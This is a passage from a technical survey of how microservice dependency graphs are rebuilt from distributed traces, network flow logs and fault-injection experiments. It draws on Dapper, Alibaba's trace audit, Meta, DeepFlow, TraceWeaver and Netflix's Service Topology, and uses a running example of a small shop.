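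Pan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent*, combine the two approaches by giving a language model the results of static analysis from several repositories. They report that information about dependencies made the resulting architecture diagrams more accurate. *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (2026) tests design rather than recovery, because the model proposes services from a written description of what a system should do, which doesn't show what the programmers went on to build. A model scored an F1 of 0.79 at naming the services, and 0.97 when the prompt included worked examples.

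None of these studies measures how well a model recovers service-to-service calls from the code of a real system. Better models may well close part of the gap, for instance by matching Checkout's queue messages to Email's subscription. But they could not recover Payments → Ledger from the shop's repositories, because the address isn't in them.

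## Rebuilding the graph from request traces

However, Payments must obtain Ledger's address whenever it runs, and a record made at the moment of the call can name both services. A distributed trace collects such records for one request. Combining many traces gives a graph of observed edges.

### How a trace is made

The best-known early account of tracing is *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso et al., 2010). It describes a system that Google had been running for over two years, whereas most earlier papers described systems at an early stage of development. A single web search at Google could involve thousands of machines and many services. An engineer who noticed a slow search might not know which services had taken part, because teams added and changed them from week to week.

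Dapper's basic record is the span, which describes one piece of work, usually one RPC, with its start and end times. Each span has its own ID and, unless it is the first, the ID of the parent span that caused it. All the spans of one request share a trace ID. When a customer of the shop places an order, the records might look like this, with short numbers in place of the random 64-bit ones that Dapper uses:

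| Trace ID | Span ID | Parent span | Service doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 1 | none | Web |
| 71 | 2 | 1 | Checkout |
| 71 | 3 | 2 | Payments |
| 71 | 4 | 3 | Ledger |
| 85 | 5 | none | Email |

The services have to pass these IDs along with the work, which is called context propagation. When Checkout starts processing the order, the tracing code attaches the trace ID and span ID to the thread doing the work. When Checkout calls Payments, the RPC library copies the IDs into the message. The RPC library in Payments reads them, opens a new span and records Checkout's span as its parent. If a program defers work, a library stores the IDs with that work and restores them when the work resumes.

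Google could put all this into a few shared libraries because nearly all its programs used the same ones for threads and RPCs. The core code came to fewer than 1,000 lines of C++ and 800 of Java, and most developers never had to think about it. Out of thousands of applications, 73 needed code to pass the IDs by hand, and a very small number communicated in ways that Dapper did not cover. Another approach records only the messages themselves and estimates statistically which ones belong together. It requires no changes to programs, but it needs more data and is less exact.

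Each machine writes its spans to a local file, and a separate program collects them into a central database. A trace is therefore assembled only afterwards, sometimes from thousands of machines, and spans can be lost on the way.

### From traces to a graph

To build the graph, a program takes each span that has a parent, looks up which service produced the parent, and adds one to the count for that pair of services. Repeating this for every trace from a chosen period gives the observed edges and an estimate of the traffic on each. Google's Service Dependencies project used Dapper's traces because dependencies change while the system runs, so configuration files alone could not reveal all of them. Jaeger also builds its system-wide graph from traces, and Netflix uses them as one source for its map.

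In the shop, trace 71 yields Web → Checkout, Checkout → Payments and Payments → Ledger. The load balancer in front of Ledger makes no difference as long as it forwards the IDs with the request. Checkout's dead code never runs, so it produces no span and no false edge to Tax.

Email appears as the root of trace 85, with no connection to the order. Checkout put the order's details in the queue but not the trace IDs, so Email's tracing library found no context and started a new trace. The customer still gets the email, and functional tests would pass. The trace would look the same if Email had been sending a scheduled newsletter, which belongs to no request. Dang and colleagues identify this ambiguity as one reason such breaks are hard to find. They detected breaks in 673 of the 1,133 services on their platform.

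Copying the IDs into every message still leaves gaps when a service batches work. If Email collects ten orders and sends all ten emails in one batch, that work has ten causes, but a Dapper span has only one trace ID, so one order would seem to have caused the whole batch. The system-wide graph would still include the edge from Checkout to Email, but the traces of the other nine orders would not.

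### Sampling and rare edges

Recording traces takes time and storage. In Google's tests on a web search cluster, tracing every request raised the average response time by 16.3%. Tracing 1 request in 16 raised it by about 2%, within the measurement error, and tracing 1 in 1,024 had no measurable effect. The first production version of Dapper sampled about 1 request in 1,024. Even then, Google's machines produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day, so the collection system discarded some of the sampled traces. It kept or dropped each trace whole, because fragments would be of little use.

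Suppose the shop handles 100,000 requests a day, all of them orders, and records 1 in 1,000. Payments then calls Fraud about 50 times a day. If c requests use an edge during some period, and the system records each request with probability s, the chance of seeing the edge at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^c

For Fraud, this gives 4.9% for one day and 78% for 30 days (1,500 calls). Reaching 95% takes about 60 days. If the traces include a fraud check, the map has four of the shop's five edges and no false ones, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. If they don't, recall drops to 0.6 and F1 to 0.75.

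A shop this small could record every request. It gets little more than one a second, and Sigelman and colleagues thought that services handling dozens a second could trace them all. Google was replacing its fixed sampling rate with adaptive sampling, which aims for a set number of traces per unit of time, so services with less traffic record a larger share of their requests. Sigelman and colleagues argued that recording only a small share of requests does little harm in busy services, because any notable pattern that occurs once there will occur thousands of times.

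That is reasonable for finding out why searches are slow, which was Dapper's main use, but less convincing for drawing a complete map. Suppose a payment service at a large company handles 100 million requests a day and calls Fraud for 50 of them. At a sampling rate of 1 in 10,000, which Google used for some high-traffic services, the edge has about a 0.5% chance of showing up on a given day. Adaptive sampling makes this worse because the caller's heavy traffic lowers the sampling rate for its rare calls too.

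Many edges may carry this little traffic. Some Alibaba services received fewer than ten calls in two weeks. For each of them, sampling 1 request in 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance of recording any of those calls.

A longer observation period catches more rare edges, but it also keeps edges that no longer exist. If services turned over steadily at the rate Uber calculated, about 7% of those running at the start of a 60-day period would be gone by the end, and the map would still show them. Waiting long enough to have a 95% chance of finding Fraud would leave some retired services like Tax on the map.

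### An audit of Alibaba's public traces

The calculations so far assume that the system keeps every record of the requests it samples. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, tested that assumption on Alibaba's two trace releases. These were then the only public traces from a large microservice deployment, and many researchers were already using them. The 2021 release covers 12 hours and 20 million traces. The 2022 release covers 13 days and an estimated 13 billion traces, and they examined 12 hours of it.

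Instead of pointing each record to its parent, Alibaba gives every call a number that describes its position in the request. A service that receives call 0.1 numbers its own calls 0.1.1, 0.1.2 and so on, so the number of dots shows how deep a call is. If the shop used this scheme, and also passed the numbers along with messages in the queue, an order with a fraud check would look like this:

| Call number | Caller | Called service | Type | Rows expected |
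|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Web | Checkout | RPC | 2 |
| 0.1 | Checkout | Payments | RPC | 2 |
| 0.1.1 | Payments | Fraud | RPC | 2 |
| 0.1.2 | Payments | Ledger | RPC | 2 |
| 0.2 | Checkout | Email | Message queue | 1 |

An RPC should produce two rows with the same number. One row records the response time that the caller measured, and the other records the time the called service spent on the work. To rebuild the request, a program collects all rows with the same trace ID and treats rows with the same number as one call. It then starts from the shortest number and attaches each call to the one whose number is the same without the last part.

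The auditors found several kinds of fault. The percentages give the share of traces with at least one instance.

| Fault | 2021 | 2022 | Effect on the rebuilt trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a call's two rows is missing | 99.48% | 85.77% | None on its shape; one response time is lost |
| A caller's or called service's name is missing | 94.2% | 67.05% | An unnamed service, unless another row has the name |
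| All rows of a call in the middle of a path are missing | 35.23% | 11.42% | The trace falls into separate pieces |
| More rows than expected share one number | 30.16% | 6.86% | Several calls merge into one |
| The caller's name does not match the service called one level up | 33% | 7.94% | A path that never existed |
| Rows with the same number name different called services | 26.84% | 2.56% | All but one of the called services may disappear |

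These rates are approximate. For 2021, the paper's text reports extra rows in 42.18% of traces and mismatched callers in 37%, both higher than in its table.

The 99.48% figure matters least for the graph. It mostly counts traces in which an RPC left one row instead of two, and the remaining row still names the caller and the called service. A better measure of damage is the share of traces whose structure was still incomplete after the auditors made trivial repairs, such as copying a missing name from a duplicate row. That share was 41.68% in 2021 and 13.58% in 2022. The doctoral dissertation *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss* (Huye, 2026) summarizes the audit as finding errors in 85–99% of traces. That is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that almost no trace has the correct structure.

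The auditors identified two causes from Alibaba's answers to users' questions about the data. In some cases the tracing system lost rows or parts of them, and in others a service failed to give each of its calls a new number. Suppose Payments calls Fraud and Ledger and labels both calls 0.1.1. A simple program would keep whichever row came first, perhaps the one for Fraud, and drop the one for Ledger. The mistake also affects later calls, because a call numbered 0.1.1.1 could have come from either service.

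### Repairing the traces

The auditors also wrote Casper, a program that uses the overlap between numbers and names to repair traces. Suppose every row for call 0.1 is missing from the shop's table. Casper takes call 0.1.1, cuts off the last part of its number and finds no call 0.1, so it adds one. It then cuts the number again, finds call 0 and stops. Call 0 went to Checkout and call 0.1.1 came from Payments, so the missing call must have gone from Checkout to Payments. If two calls in a row are missing, Casper can add both, but it can't name the service between them.

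When calls share a number, Casper estimates how many there are and gives each a new label. In the 2022 data, an RPC leaves at most two rows, so n rows for the same called service mean at least n/2 calls, rounded up. The true count may be higher because some rows may be missing. Casper then tries to match later calls to these calls by service name. If Payments called Fraud once and Ledger once under the same number, a later call from Ledger must belong under the Ledger call. If Payments called Ledger twice under that number, the records do not show which of the two led to the later call, so Casper deletes the later call and everything below it.

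Casper raised the share of fully connected traces from 58.32% to 83.82% in a random sample of about 2.2 million traces from 2021, and from 86.42% to 98.6% in a random sample of about 5.1 million from 2022.

The audit shows that discarding damaged traces instead of rebuilding them makes the company's requests look much simpler than they are. In the 2021 sample, traces rebuilt by Casper contained 33.08 services on average, counting repeat visits. Discarding every trace with a structural fault lowered the average to 12.22. Long traces are more likely to be discarded because they have more places for a fault to occur. If each call had a 1% chance of a fault, independently of the others, about 90% of traces with ten calls would survive the filter, but only 37% of those with a hundred.

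Ignoring the faults distorted the results less, giving an average of 29.11 services per trace. The typical trace was the same size either way, and the differences were among the larger traces. The auditors still advise caution about research that uses the 2021 data without explaining how it handled the faults. They single out a widely used 2021 analysis of Alibaba's services by Luo and colleagues, whose data included the public release.

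Casper's own figures also need caution, because there was no independent record of the requests to compare them with. Casper counts a trace as complete when it can place every call it finds. If the shop lost the row for call 0.2, from Checkout to Email, nothing else in the trace would refer to that call, so the trace would still count as complete. Huye and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect calls lost before the first recorded number or after the last. A trace that begins at a deep level may be missing its first calls, or it may have started there, as some of Alibaba's traces do. The 98.6% is therefore the share of traces with no detectable gaps left, and the share that match what really happened could be lower.

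These faults damage the system-wide graph less than the call graphs of single requests. Each Alibaba row lists both the caller and the called service, so a surviving row supplies an edge even if its number is wrong. When Casper cannot determine which of two calls to Ledger led to a later call, the later call is still evidence of an edge from Ledger. One good row in two weeks is enough to put a busy edge in the graph.

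That reassurance holds only if the tracing system drops rows at random, in which case common edges would almost certainly survive and rare ones would be at risk. Winchester and colleagues believe the gaps are systematic. If they are, collecting traces for longer does not help, because a call the system never records will still be missing after a year.

Alibaba's scheme is more robust to missing spans than most, though it requires a longer label on every message. In the shop's earlier table of five spans, each span identifies only its parent. If the span for Payments went missing, Ledger's span would point to a parent that doesn't exist, and the graph-building program would lose both Checkout → Payments and Payments → Ledger. According to the audit, OpenTelemetry, a popular open-source standard for tracing, stores no redundant information of the kind Casper relies on.

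Huye's dissertation proposes a compromise called bridges. Services pass along small amounts of extra information, called breadcrumbs, which a program can use to reconnect a trace when some of its records are lost. The three versions make different trade-offs between accuracy and overhead, and a prototype for OpenTelemetry added little overhead. Bridges cannot help with a service that records nothing and passes nothing on.

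### Meta's services and its shortened traces

In an earlier study of Meta, the same Tufts group had access to internal data. Huye and colleagues built the system-wide graph from logs of every service's deployment and communication, which Meta had kept for 22 months, from March 2021 to December 2022. They did not use traces for this graph, since traces covered only a sample of requests and the logs covered every deployed service.

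Many of the 18,500 entries in the list of services on the last day of the period were not services in the usual sense. On an average day, about 60% of the names belonged to a platform for running machine-learning models, which registered each customer's model as a separate service so that each could scale independently. A scheduler for machine-learning training appeared as a single service with more than 270,000 instances, or running copies. Excluding the platform and the scheduler leaves 7,400 services and reduces the number of instances from over 12 million to 11.2 million.

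The researchers found these oddities by looking for unusual patterns in the names and then asking Meta's engineers. They report that Meta has no systematic way to identify them, so there may be others. The service with the most callers, a store of passwords and other credentials, had 14,084, but 78% of those were entries of this kind. The ordinary service with the most callers had 2,968. An engineer changing the credentials store would need to know which of its callers were really one platform.

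The paper also gives two different edge counts, 393,622 in one place and "over 180,000" in another. The lower count fits the paper's averages better. Services that call others call 12 of them on average, which allows at most about 230,000 edges among 18,500 services. The choice of count affects Winchester and colleagues' conclusion that Meta's graph is about ten times as dense as Alibaba's, where density is the share of all possible edges that exist. With 180,000 edges, Meta's graph would be only about four times as dense.

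Meta's list of services changes every day. Over the 22 months, about 180,000 new names appeared, and 89.7% of them had disappeared by the end. Most of this turnover came from the machine-learning models, and 54% of the unusual entries lasted less than a week. Only 7.7% of ordinary services were gone within a week, and 40% were present throughout the period. For Alibaba, Winchester and colleagues counted 64 services created and 157 removed in 14 days. They inferred this from when copies of each service were running, because the data doesn't include creation and removal dates.

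For individual requests, the Meta study did use traces, 6.5 million of them from one day. They came from Canopy, Meta's tracing system, in which engineers can attach a sampling rule to any service. One of the study's three rules applied to a service that ranks items such as posts in a feed. Because other services call this one, its traces always began partway through a request. The shop would have the same problem if it tried to find Fraud's callers with a rule on Fraud that records every request it receives. Each trace would show what Fraud did and which services it called, but not the edge from Payments.

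Some traces also ended too early. Canopy stops recording when a service exceeds its limit on trace data, some services have no tracing code, and some records get lost. When a caller's record shows that it sent a message but the called service left no record, Canopy inserts a placeholder. Some placeholders stand for known databases, but most stand for unknown services, and the traces do not show what happened beyond them. The problem was worst deep inside requests. In the ranking service's traces, 80% of the paths that reached the third level ended in a placeholder there, and none of these were known databases. The average trace from that service was only 2.3 levels deep, though, so most of its traces were unaffected.

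These figures probably understate the problem for Meta as a whole. Huye and colleagues chose three important business functions partly because the services involved were likely to pass on the context correctly and have descriptive names. They did not measure the gaps in less important parts of the company, where engineers may have had less reason to maintain tracing code.

### How much requests of the same kind vary

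Sampling would matter less if all requests of one kind made the same calls, because a few traces would be enough. Winchester and colleagues tested whether they do, using Alibaba's 2022 data. They grouped requests by customer-facing function, such as searching for a product or placing an order, and compared the sets of calls the requests made with the Jaccard index, which Zhong and colleagues also applied to Java analysers.

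Most functions (59%) had only one call graph. Winchester and colleagues think this is largely because the data includes a lot of management and testing activity that runs only occasionally. One function had just over three million different call graphs. Among functions with more than one call graph, 28.5% had graphs with an average similarity below 0.5, and 6.5% had graphs with no similarity at all.

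Most functions had a dominant call graph that occurred more often than the others, but the others sometimes differed from it greatly. For functions where the dominant graph accounted for more than three quarters of requests, 35% of the other graphs had a similarity to it of less than 0.5, and 15% shared no calls with it. Ordinary program behaviour could explain some of this, since a request answered from a cache may skip most of the usual calls, and a service under strain may switch to a backup. Gaps in the records could also produce this pattern if they are less systematic than Winchester and colleagues believe.

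The Meta study found something similar for single services. It examined which set of endpoints each endpoint called while handling a request. Between 72% and 82% of the endpoints that made calls, depending on the business function, called one particular set more than half the time. Yet these endpoints called 12 to 28 different sets on average, and only 27% of the endpoints that a caller ever used appeared in more than half of its sets.

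An engineer who examines a few dozen traces of a function will learn its usual call graph but may miss most of the others. Suppose 90% of a function's requests follow the usual graph, and 100 rarer graphs share the remaining 10% equally. Each rare graph then accounts for 1 request in 1,000. After 1,000 recorded traces, about 37 of the 100 will not have appeared.

The system-wide graph is easier to complete because it combines traces from the whole company, and an edge that is rare in one function's traces may be common in another's. Combining traces doesn't help find an edge like Payments → Fraud, which occurs rarely and in only one kind of request.

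### Calls that leave no record

The audits of the Alibaba and Meta traces find missing data by comparing records with each other. They look for a call number without a parent, two rows that disagree, or a message sent to a service that recorded nothing. They cannot detect a call that neither the caller nor the called service recorded, because it leaves no inconsistency.

A graph built from traces can miss an edge between two services that do communicate. Both services may have no tracing code, perhaps because they came from an outside supplier or communicate in an unusual way. The sampling system may never have picked a request that made the call. The call may also belong to an emergency procedure that nobody has needed since tracing began. In all these cases, the graph looks the same as it would if the two services never communicated.

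Sigelman and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to work out how many of Google's production processes Dapper covered. Processes that produce no trace data do not appear in Dapper, so they could not be counted. The team estimated that nearly every production process supported tracing, because the libraries containing the tracing code were used almost everywhere. That is a sensible argument for a company with such uniform software, but it only estimates how many processes could produce traces, not how many edges the traces contained.

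Measuring the missing edges requires a second data source that doesn't depend on the tracing code. Even a program without tracing code has to use the operating system to send a message over the network.

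## Watching network traffic and merging several sources

A network record therefore covers programs that tracing misses. It gives two addresses, a time and an amount of data for each connection. If Checkout calls Payments directly, anyone who knows which service is at each address can draw the edge. But the record does not show why Checkout made the call. Checkout may be handling fifty orders when it contacts Payments, and the message need not identify which one it is for.

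### Guessing causes from timing

Researchers were already trying to infer these reasons in the early 2000s. In *Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes*, Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues (2003) set out to find the slow spots on the most common paths through systems made of components from many vendors, usually without source code. Their project, known as Project 5, used a log of messages and required no knowledge of what the components did or what the messages meant.

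Project 5 looked for nesting among calls that get an answer. Suppose Checkout receives order A at 0 milliseconds and answers it at 100, and its call to Payments lasts from 20 to 80. The call falls within the time Checkout spent handling A, so A may have caused it. If Checkout also handled order B from 10 to 90, the call fits inside both. According to Zhang's university course summary, *Performance debugging for distributed systems of black boxes*, the algorithm scores the possible combinations of services and delay and picks the parent with the highest score. If most calls to Payments leave about 20 milliseconds after an order arrives, the algorithm picks A.

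Project 5's other method ignores individual calls. Ferguson (2009), in *11/5 Reviews*, a student's review, explains that it treats the flow of messages as a signal that varies over time and applies cross-correlation. Let x(t) be the number of messages from Web to Checkout in millisecond t, and y(t) the number from Checkout to Payments. For each possible delay d, a program computes

C(d) = Σₜ x(t) · y(t + d)

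If orders usually lead to payment calls 20 milliseconds later, C has a peak at d = 20. This method does not need to pair requests with responses, so it could also connect messages entering a queue with those leaving it.

In *WAP5* (Reynolds, Wiener and colleagues), some of the same researchers extended the approach to systems spread across distant sites. Sherlock (2007) and Orion (2008) infer which services depend on which by analysing the delay between a service receiving a request and contacting another service, according to *TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024).

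All of these methods rely on repetition. A fraud check that follows 1 payment in 2,000 barely changes C(d). The log would still contain the call from Payments to Fraud, so the graph would include that edge, but it would be hard to link the call back to the customer's order. Timing can also suggest false links, because two services that get busy at the same moments look related even if neither causes the other's work.

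### Capturing calls in the operating system

More recent tools collect much more than message times by using eBPF, which loads small programs into the Linux kernel. The kernel checks these programs before running them, and the applications need no changes or restarts.

DeepFlow hooks into ten system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Network-Centric Distributed Tracing with DeepFlow*). Five receive data and five send it. Programs in any language use the same calls, so DeepFlow can cover them all. It can also read messages inside a program before they are encrypted.

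DeepFlow pairs each request with its answer to form a span, then links the spans using details that already exist:

- **Inside a service**, it uses the thread, the unit in which the operating system schedules a program's work. If a thread receives a request on one connection and next sends a request on another, DeepFlow assumes that the incoming request caused the outgoing one.
- **Between services**, it uses the numbers that the network protocol TCP gives to the data it sends. Forwarding a message across the network does not change these numbers, so Checkout's outgoing message and Payments' incoming one have the same number.
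- **Through proxies** such as Nginx and Envoy, which pass other programs' requests along, it uses an identifier that the proxy itself attaches to each request.

Shen and colleagues report that one company spent a day looking for the cause of a timeout, then installed DeepFlow and found a faulty copy of Nginx within 15 minutes. In a test application, DeepFlow reduced requests handled per second by 7%, compared with 4% for Jaeger, but it produced 18 spans per trace to Jaeger's 4. These are good reasons to use DeepFlow, but the evaluation measured speed, storage and query time, and did not compare DeepFlow's links with a known correct answer.

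Ashok and colleagues tested the thread rule on applications where they knew which request caused each call. The rule fails when a thread handles several requests at once. Suppose a thread in Checkout receives order 1, starts reading a file for it, and receives order 2 while waiting. When the file arrives, the thread calls Payments for order 1. The rule attributes this call to order 2 because that was the last request to come in. The rule also fails when one thread hands work to another, as in programs that use common RPC libraries.

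TraceWeaver uses statistics to infer which incoming request caused each outgoing call. Suppose two orders reach Checkout at 0 and 4 milliseconds, and calls to Payments leave at 10 and 12. The average delay is 11 − 2 = 9 milliseconds however the calls are matched to the orders. Pairing them in sequence gives delays of 10 and 8, while crossing them gives 12 and 6. If delays follow a normal distribution with a mean of 9 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 2, the pairing in sequence is about seven times as likely.

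The real program first discards impossible pairings, such as a call to Payments that ended after Checkout had answered the customer. It scores the rest by adding the logarithms of their probabilities, and chooses the best set of pairings for a whole batch of requests, so that no call has two parents. It then uses those pairings to estimate the delays more accurately and repeats the process.

On three test applications with 6, 7 and 14 services, TraceWeaver rebuilt 93% of traces correctly, compared with 70% for the best existing method, using Jaeger's traces as the correct answers. The thread rule was about 80% accurate when the system was quiet and got worse as traffic rose. Ashok and colleagues tested that rule with their own version of an older system, not with DeepFlow itself, and where thread numbers were unavailable they assumed that one thread had handled everything. DeepFlow might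 do better because it also tracks some kinds of work within threads and uses the proxies' identifiers.

The researchers also tested TraceWeaver on the 15 most common call graphs in Alibaba's traces and got accuracies between 80% and 99%. Alibaba had recorded only 0.5% of requests, and the long intervals between them made pairing easy, so the researchers moved the requests closer together in time. They measured accuracy against Alibaba's own records, which may be incomplete. *Nahida*, a paper on another eBPF tracer, reports tracking over 92% of requests even under heavy load.

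These percentages don't measure the accuracy of a service dependency graph. If TraceWeaver confuses two customers' payments, the edge from Checkout to Payments is still correct. Even a perfect score would not mean that the graph was complete, because TraceWeaver needs the call graph as an input. It normally gets that graph by replaying past requests one at a time in a test environment. If none of the replayed payments triggered a fraud check, the graph would be missing Fraud. Ashok and colleagues leave requests that call previously unseen endpoints to future work.

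### Load balancers and queues

Correct pairing does affect the graph when traffic passes through an intermediary. In the shop, the network record contains a connection from Payments to the load balancer and others from the balancer to the copies of Ledger, but none directly from Payments to Ledger. A program can join the two hops into the right edge only because this balancer serves nothing except Ledger.

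Suppose three callers and four target services share one balancer. Joining every caller to every target gives 3 × 4 = 12 candidate edges. As few as four may be real, since each target must have at least one caller. Precision could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, and the joined map would look the same in every case.

To find the real edges, a tool must match each incoming connection with the outgoing one that carries the same work. When a machine rewrites addresses, its kernel keeps a table that maps each original connection to the rewritten one. An engineer at Coroot, a monitoring software company, describes reading this table because the first destination in the record is often not the final one (nikolay_sivko, in *How Netflix Accurately Attributes eBPF Flow Logs*, a forum thread).

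Datadog, another monitoring company, originally listened for every update to the table, according to a Linux Foundation publication. This took so much processing on busy machines that Datadog limited the rate. Its software then dropped some updates and could not tell which machine was really at the other end of some connections.

Queues hide pairings in the same way, because Checkout and Email each connect to the queue, not to each other. If three services send messages and four receive them, there are again 12 candidate pairs. The topic name would narrow them down, but connection records don't include it. DeepFlow reads the messages but can't link them through a queue either, because it assumes that a thread processes one message at a time. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for queues.

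Before the hops are joined, a day's network record of the shop has eight lines, including those to the balancer, the queue and the store that holds Ledger's address. Only three are edges of the true graph, so precision is 0.38, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.46. Resolving the balancer and removing the other infrastructure leaves Web → Checkout, Checkout → Payments, Payments → Ledger and Payments → Fraud. Precision rises to 1, recall to 0.8 and F1 to 0.89.

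This matches the score for the traces that happened to include a fraud check, but it takes one day instead of about two months, because the network record isn't sampled and Payments calls Fraud about 50 times a day. The edge from Checkout to Email is still missing. The shop could add it with a rule that connects every service that uses the queue, but that would be safe only while the queue has one sender and one reader.

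### Putting the right names on addresses

So far the shop's engineers have known which service was at each address. In a large cloud system, these assignments change constantly as copies of services start and stop. If an address passes from Ledger to Fraud at noon and the map-making program gets the update five minutes late, it records calls made to Fraud at that address in the meantime as calls to Ledger. This can create a false edge and hide a real one.

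*How Netflix Accurately Attributes eBPF Flow Logs* (2025), sysdesign-wiki's summary of an article by Netflix's engineers, describes a system that receives about 5 million flow logs a second. Each log is a record of one network connection, which a small program on each machine captures using eBPF. To find out which service was at each address, Netflix relied on Sonar, a separate system that looked for address changes and announced them, but some announcements came late or out of order.

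Netflix could check the accuracy of its flow logs for Zuul, the gateway that routes incoming requests to other services, because Zuul's configuration lists where it sends them. The logs had the wrong service for about 40% of Zuul's reported dependencies, so the map had a precision of roughly 0.6 for Zuul even though it was built directly from observed traffic.

In the new design, the program that captures a connection also identifies the local service at that moment and records how long the connection lasted. The combined flow logs show which service held each address and when, so the system can look up the other end of a connection in records from that end's machine. According to sysdesign-wiki, Netflix compared two weeks of results with Zuul's configuration and found no wrong service names.

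The check was a good one because the configuration did not come from the flow logs. But it covered only one service, which was unusual because most services have no reliable list of what they call. It also tested precision by looking for wrong names, and the published result does not count missing dependencies.

### Netflix's Service Topology

Netflix uses flow logs as one of three sources for Service Topology, a live map of its thousands of services. *From Silos to Service Topology* (Jain, Sukumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the idea came from a review of thousands of support requests that Netflix's engineers had made over four years. The engineers kept asking what their service depended on and what depended on it, whether a failure was their own or came from elsewhere, and which services a shutdown would affect. They also asked what had recently changed in their call path, and why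 a service appeared as "Unknown" in their measurements.

This is better evidence than most operators' accounts because the engineers wrote these requests to get help, not to justify a new tool. The requests show that experienced staff at a company with extensive monitoring could not easily answer basic questions about the graph. But the post does not give the number of requests for each question, so it is unclear how many a correct list of calls would have answered.

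Before building Service Topology, Netflix had tried outside products and its own prototypes. According to InfoQ's *How Netflix Maps Thousands of Microservices in Real-Time*, maps that were hours old were useless because teams release new versions several times a day, and designs that worked at a smaller scale failed at Netflix's. The team also concluded that an incomplete or incorrect map was worse than none, since it led engineers to wrong conclusions during incidents. No single source was good enough, so Service Topology keeps a separate graph for each of three sources.

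| Source | What it adds | What Netflix says it misses |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF flow logs | Connections between services, whether or not their code reports anything | Which endpoint the caller used |
| Measurements that services emit when they call each other | Endpoints, errors and response times | Calls by services that don't emit them |
| Distributed traces | The paths of actual requests | Rare calls, because of sampling |

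The flow logs need the most processing because they record hops through intermediaries. InfoQ's *How Netflix Scaled Its Real-Time Service Map* describes a pipeline with three stages. The first reads the logs from Kafka, a system that stores streams of records for other programs to read. It discards invalid records and groups the rest into five-minute windows. At 5 million logs a second, one window would hold 1.5 billion. The second stage combines the traffic into and out of each load balancer, gateway or proxy and replaces the hops with direct edges. The third adds details such as each service's owner and health, then stores the graph.

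An earlier version of Netflix's system had only two stages, according to thenote.app's *Building Service Topology at Scale*. To resolve an intermediary, one machine has to collect all the traffic that passed through that intermediary, and popular services could send the machine up to 100 times the usual amount. The same machine was also looking up owners and health. Separating these jobs let Netflix spread the work across machines again after resolving the intermediaries.

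When the database can't keep up, each stage slows the one before it until the pipeline stops reading from Kafka. The records wait there, so the map is out of date for a while but doesn't lose edges. Netflix prefers this to dropping records. Kafka normally deletes records after a set time, so this protects the map only if the database recovers before then.

Engineers can also see the dependency graph as it was at an earlier time, such as just before an outage. The system reconstructs it from summaries of past windows and a history of changes to each property, which avoids storing a full copy for every window. The history also shows directly what changed recently.

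### Whether network traffic makes the map complete

Jain and colleagues write that flow logs "ensure completeness" and that with them Netflix does not miss anything. The claim is reasonable in that missing tracing code and sampling don't affect a record made in the kernel, but it is too strong for the map as a whole.

Flow logs, like traces, lack emergency routes unused since recording began. On Netflix's live map, edges fade when calls stop, so a rarely used edge may also come and go. At 50 fraud checks a day, a five-minute window would include at least one only about 16% of the time. If the map dropped an edge after an hour without calls, the edge to Fraud would be missing about 12% of the time. Keeping edges longer would fix this, but the map would also show retired services such as Tax.

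Netflix also cannot run its recording program everywhere, and sysdesign-wiki lists load balancers managed by the cloud provider and services belonging to other companies among the exceptions. For the balancers, Netflix still uses the old announcements of address changes, which it considers accurate enough because these addresses rarely change. The caller's log shows a connection to such a balancer, but the pairing on the other side must come from another source. The published accounts do not explain how the second stage decides which of several callers reached which of several targets, so it is unclear whether it avoids the problem of the 12 candidate edges.

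Merging the sources can't correct all of these faults. When an engineer asks for the combined map, the system returns every edge that appears in at least one of the three graphs, so it keeps every false edge, as the combined static tools do. If the flow logs were as inaccurate as Zuul's once were, the combined map would contain all their wrong dependencies, however good the traces were.

Merging also can't recover an edge that every source misses. In the shop example, static analysis, traces and flow logs all miss Checkout → Email, each for a different reason. Combining them gives the other four edges, plus the false edge to Tax from the source code.

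Keeping the three graphs separate at least makes it possible to compare them and estimate how many edges are missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the number of animals they catch twice, and the same formula works for edges. If two sources contain n₁ and n₂ real edges, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. With 900 edges in flow logs, 800 in traces and 720 in both, the estimate is 1,000. The combined map would have 980, so about 20 would be missing.

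The formula assumes that an edge missing from one source is no more likely to be missing from the other. Rare calls and messages through queues break that assumption, which makes the estimate too low. For the shop, traces and flow logs would each find the same four edges, and the formula would give a total of four.

Neither Jain and colleagues' post nor InfoQ's two reports give precision or recall for the finished map. These figures matter because Netflix's own rule is that a wrong or incomplete map is worse than none. Jain and colleagues also write that engineers can see "exactly what will be impacted" before taking a service down, but even a map with every edge would show that only if it marked which edges are fail-close.

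## Experiments on production systems at TikTok and Uber

Engineers can test whether an edge is fail-close by making the call fail and watching the caller. Experiments like this help determine whether a request causes a particular call and whether it needs that call to succeed. Traces and flow logs, which only record what happens without intervention, often leave both questions open.

Suppose the shop's flow logs show that Email is busiest when Web receives the most orders. Each order may cause an email, or both services may be busy in the evening because customers are at home and Email sends its newsletters then. If engineers place 500 test orders at four in the morning and Email sends 500 more messages than usual, the orders caused them. If the engineers then shut Email down and orders still go through, the edge is fail-open.

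### The case for disturbing a system

*An Active Approach to Characterizing Dynamic Dependencies for Problem Determination* (Brown, Kar and Keller, IBM, 2000) made this argument before microservices existed. It argued that watching a system shows which events occur together but not which causes which, and misses any dependency that isn't used during that time. Engineers who deliberately disturb a component know where the resulting problem began, and they can do this to every component, including those that rarely fail on their own.

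Brown and colleagues' method takes a list of components, attaches monitors, runs a typical workload and disturbs the components at different intensities. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each disturbance affects each measurement. They tried the method on a small online bookshop with 14 kinds of customer action, to find which database tables each action needed. Of 140 possible dependencies, 42 were real. The method found 41 of them and reported no false ones, so its precision was 1 and its recall 0.98.

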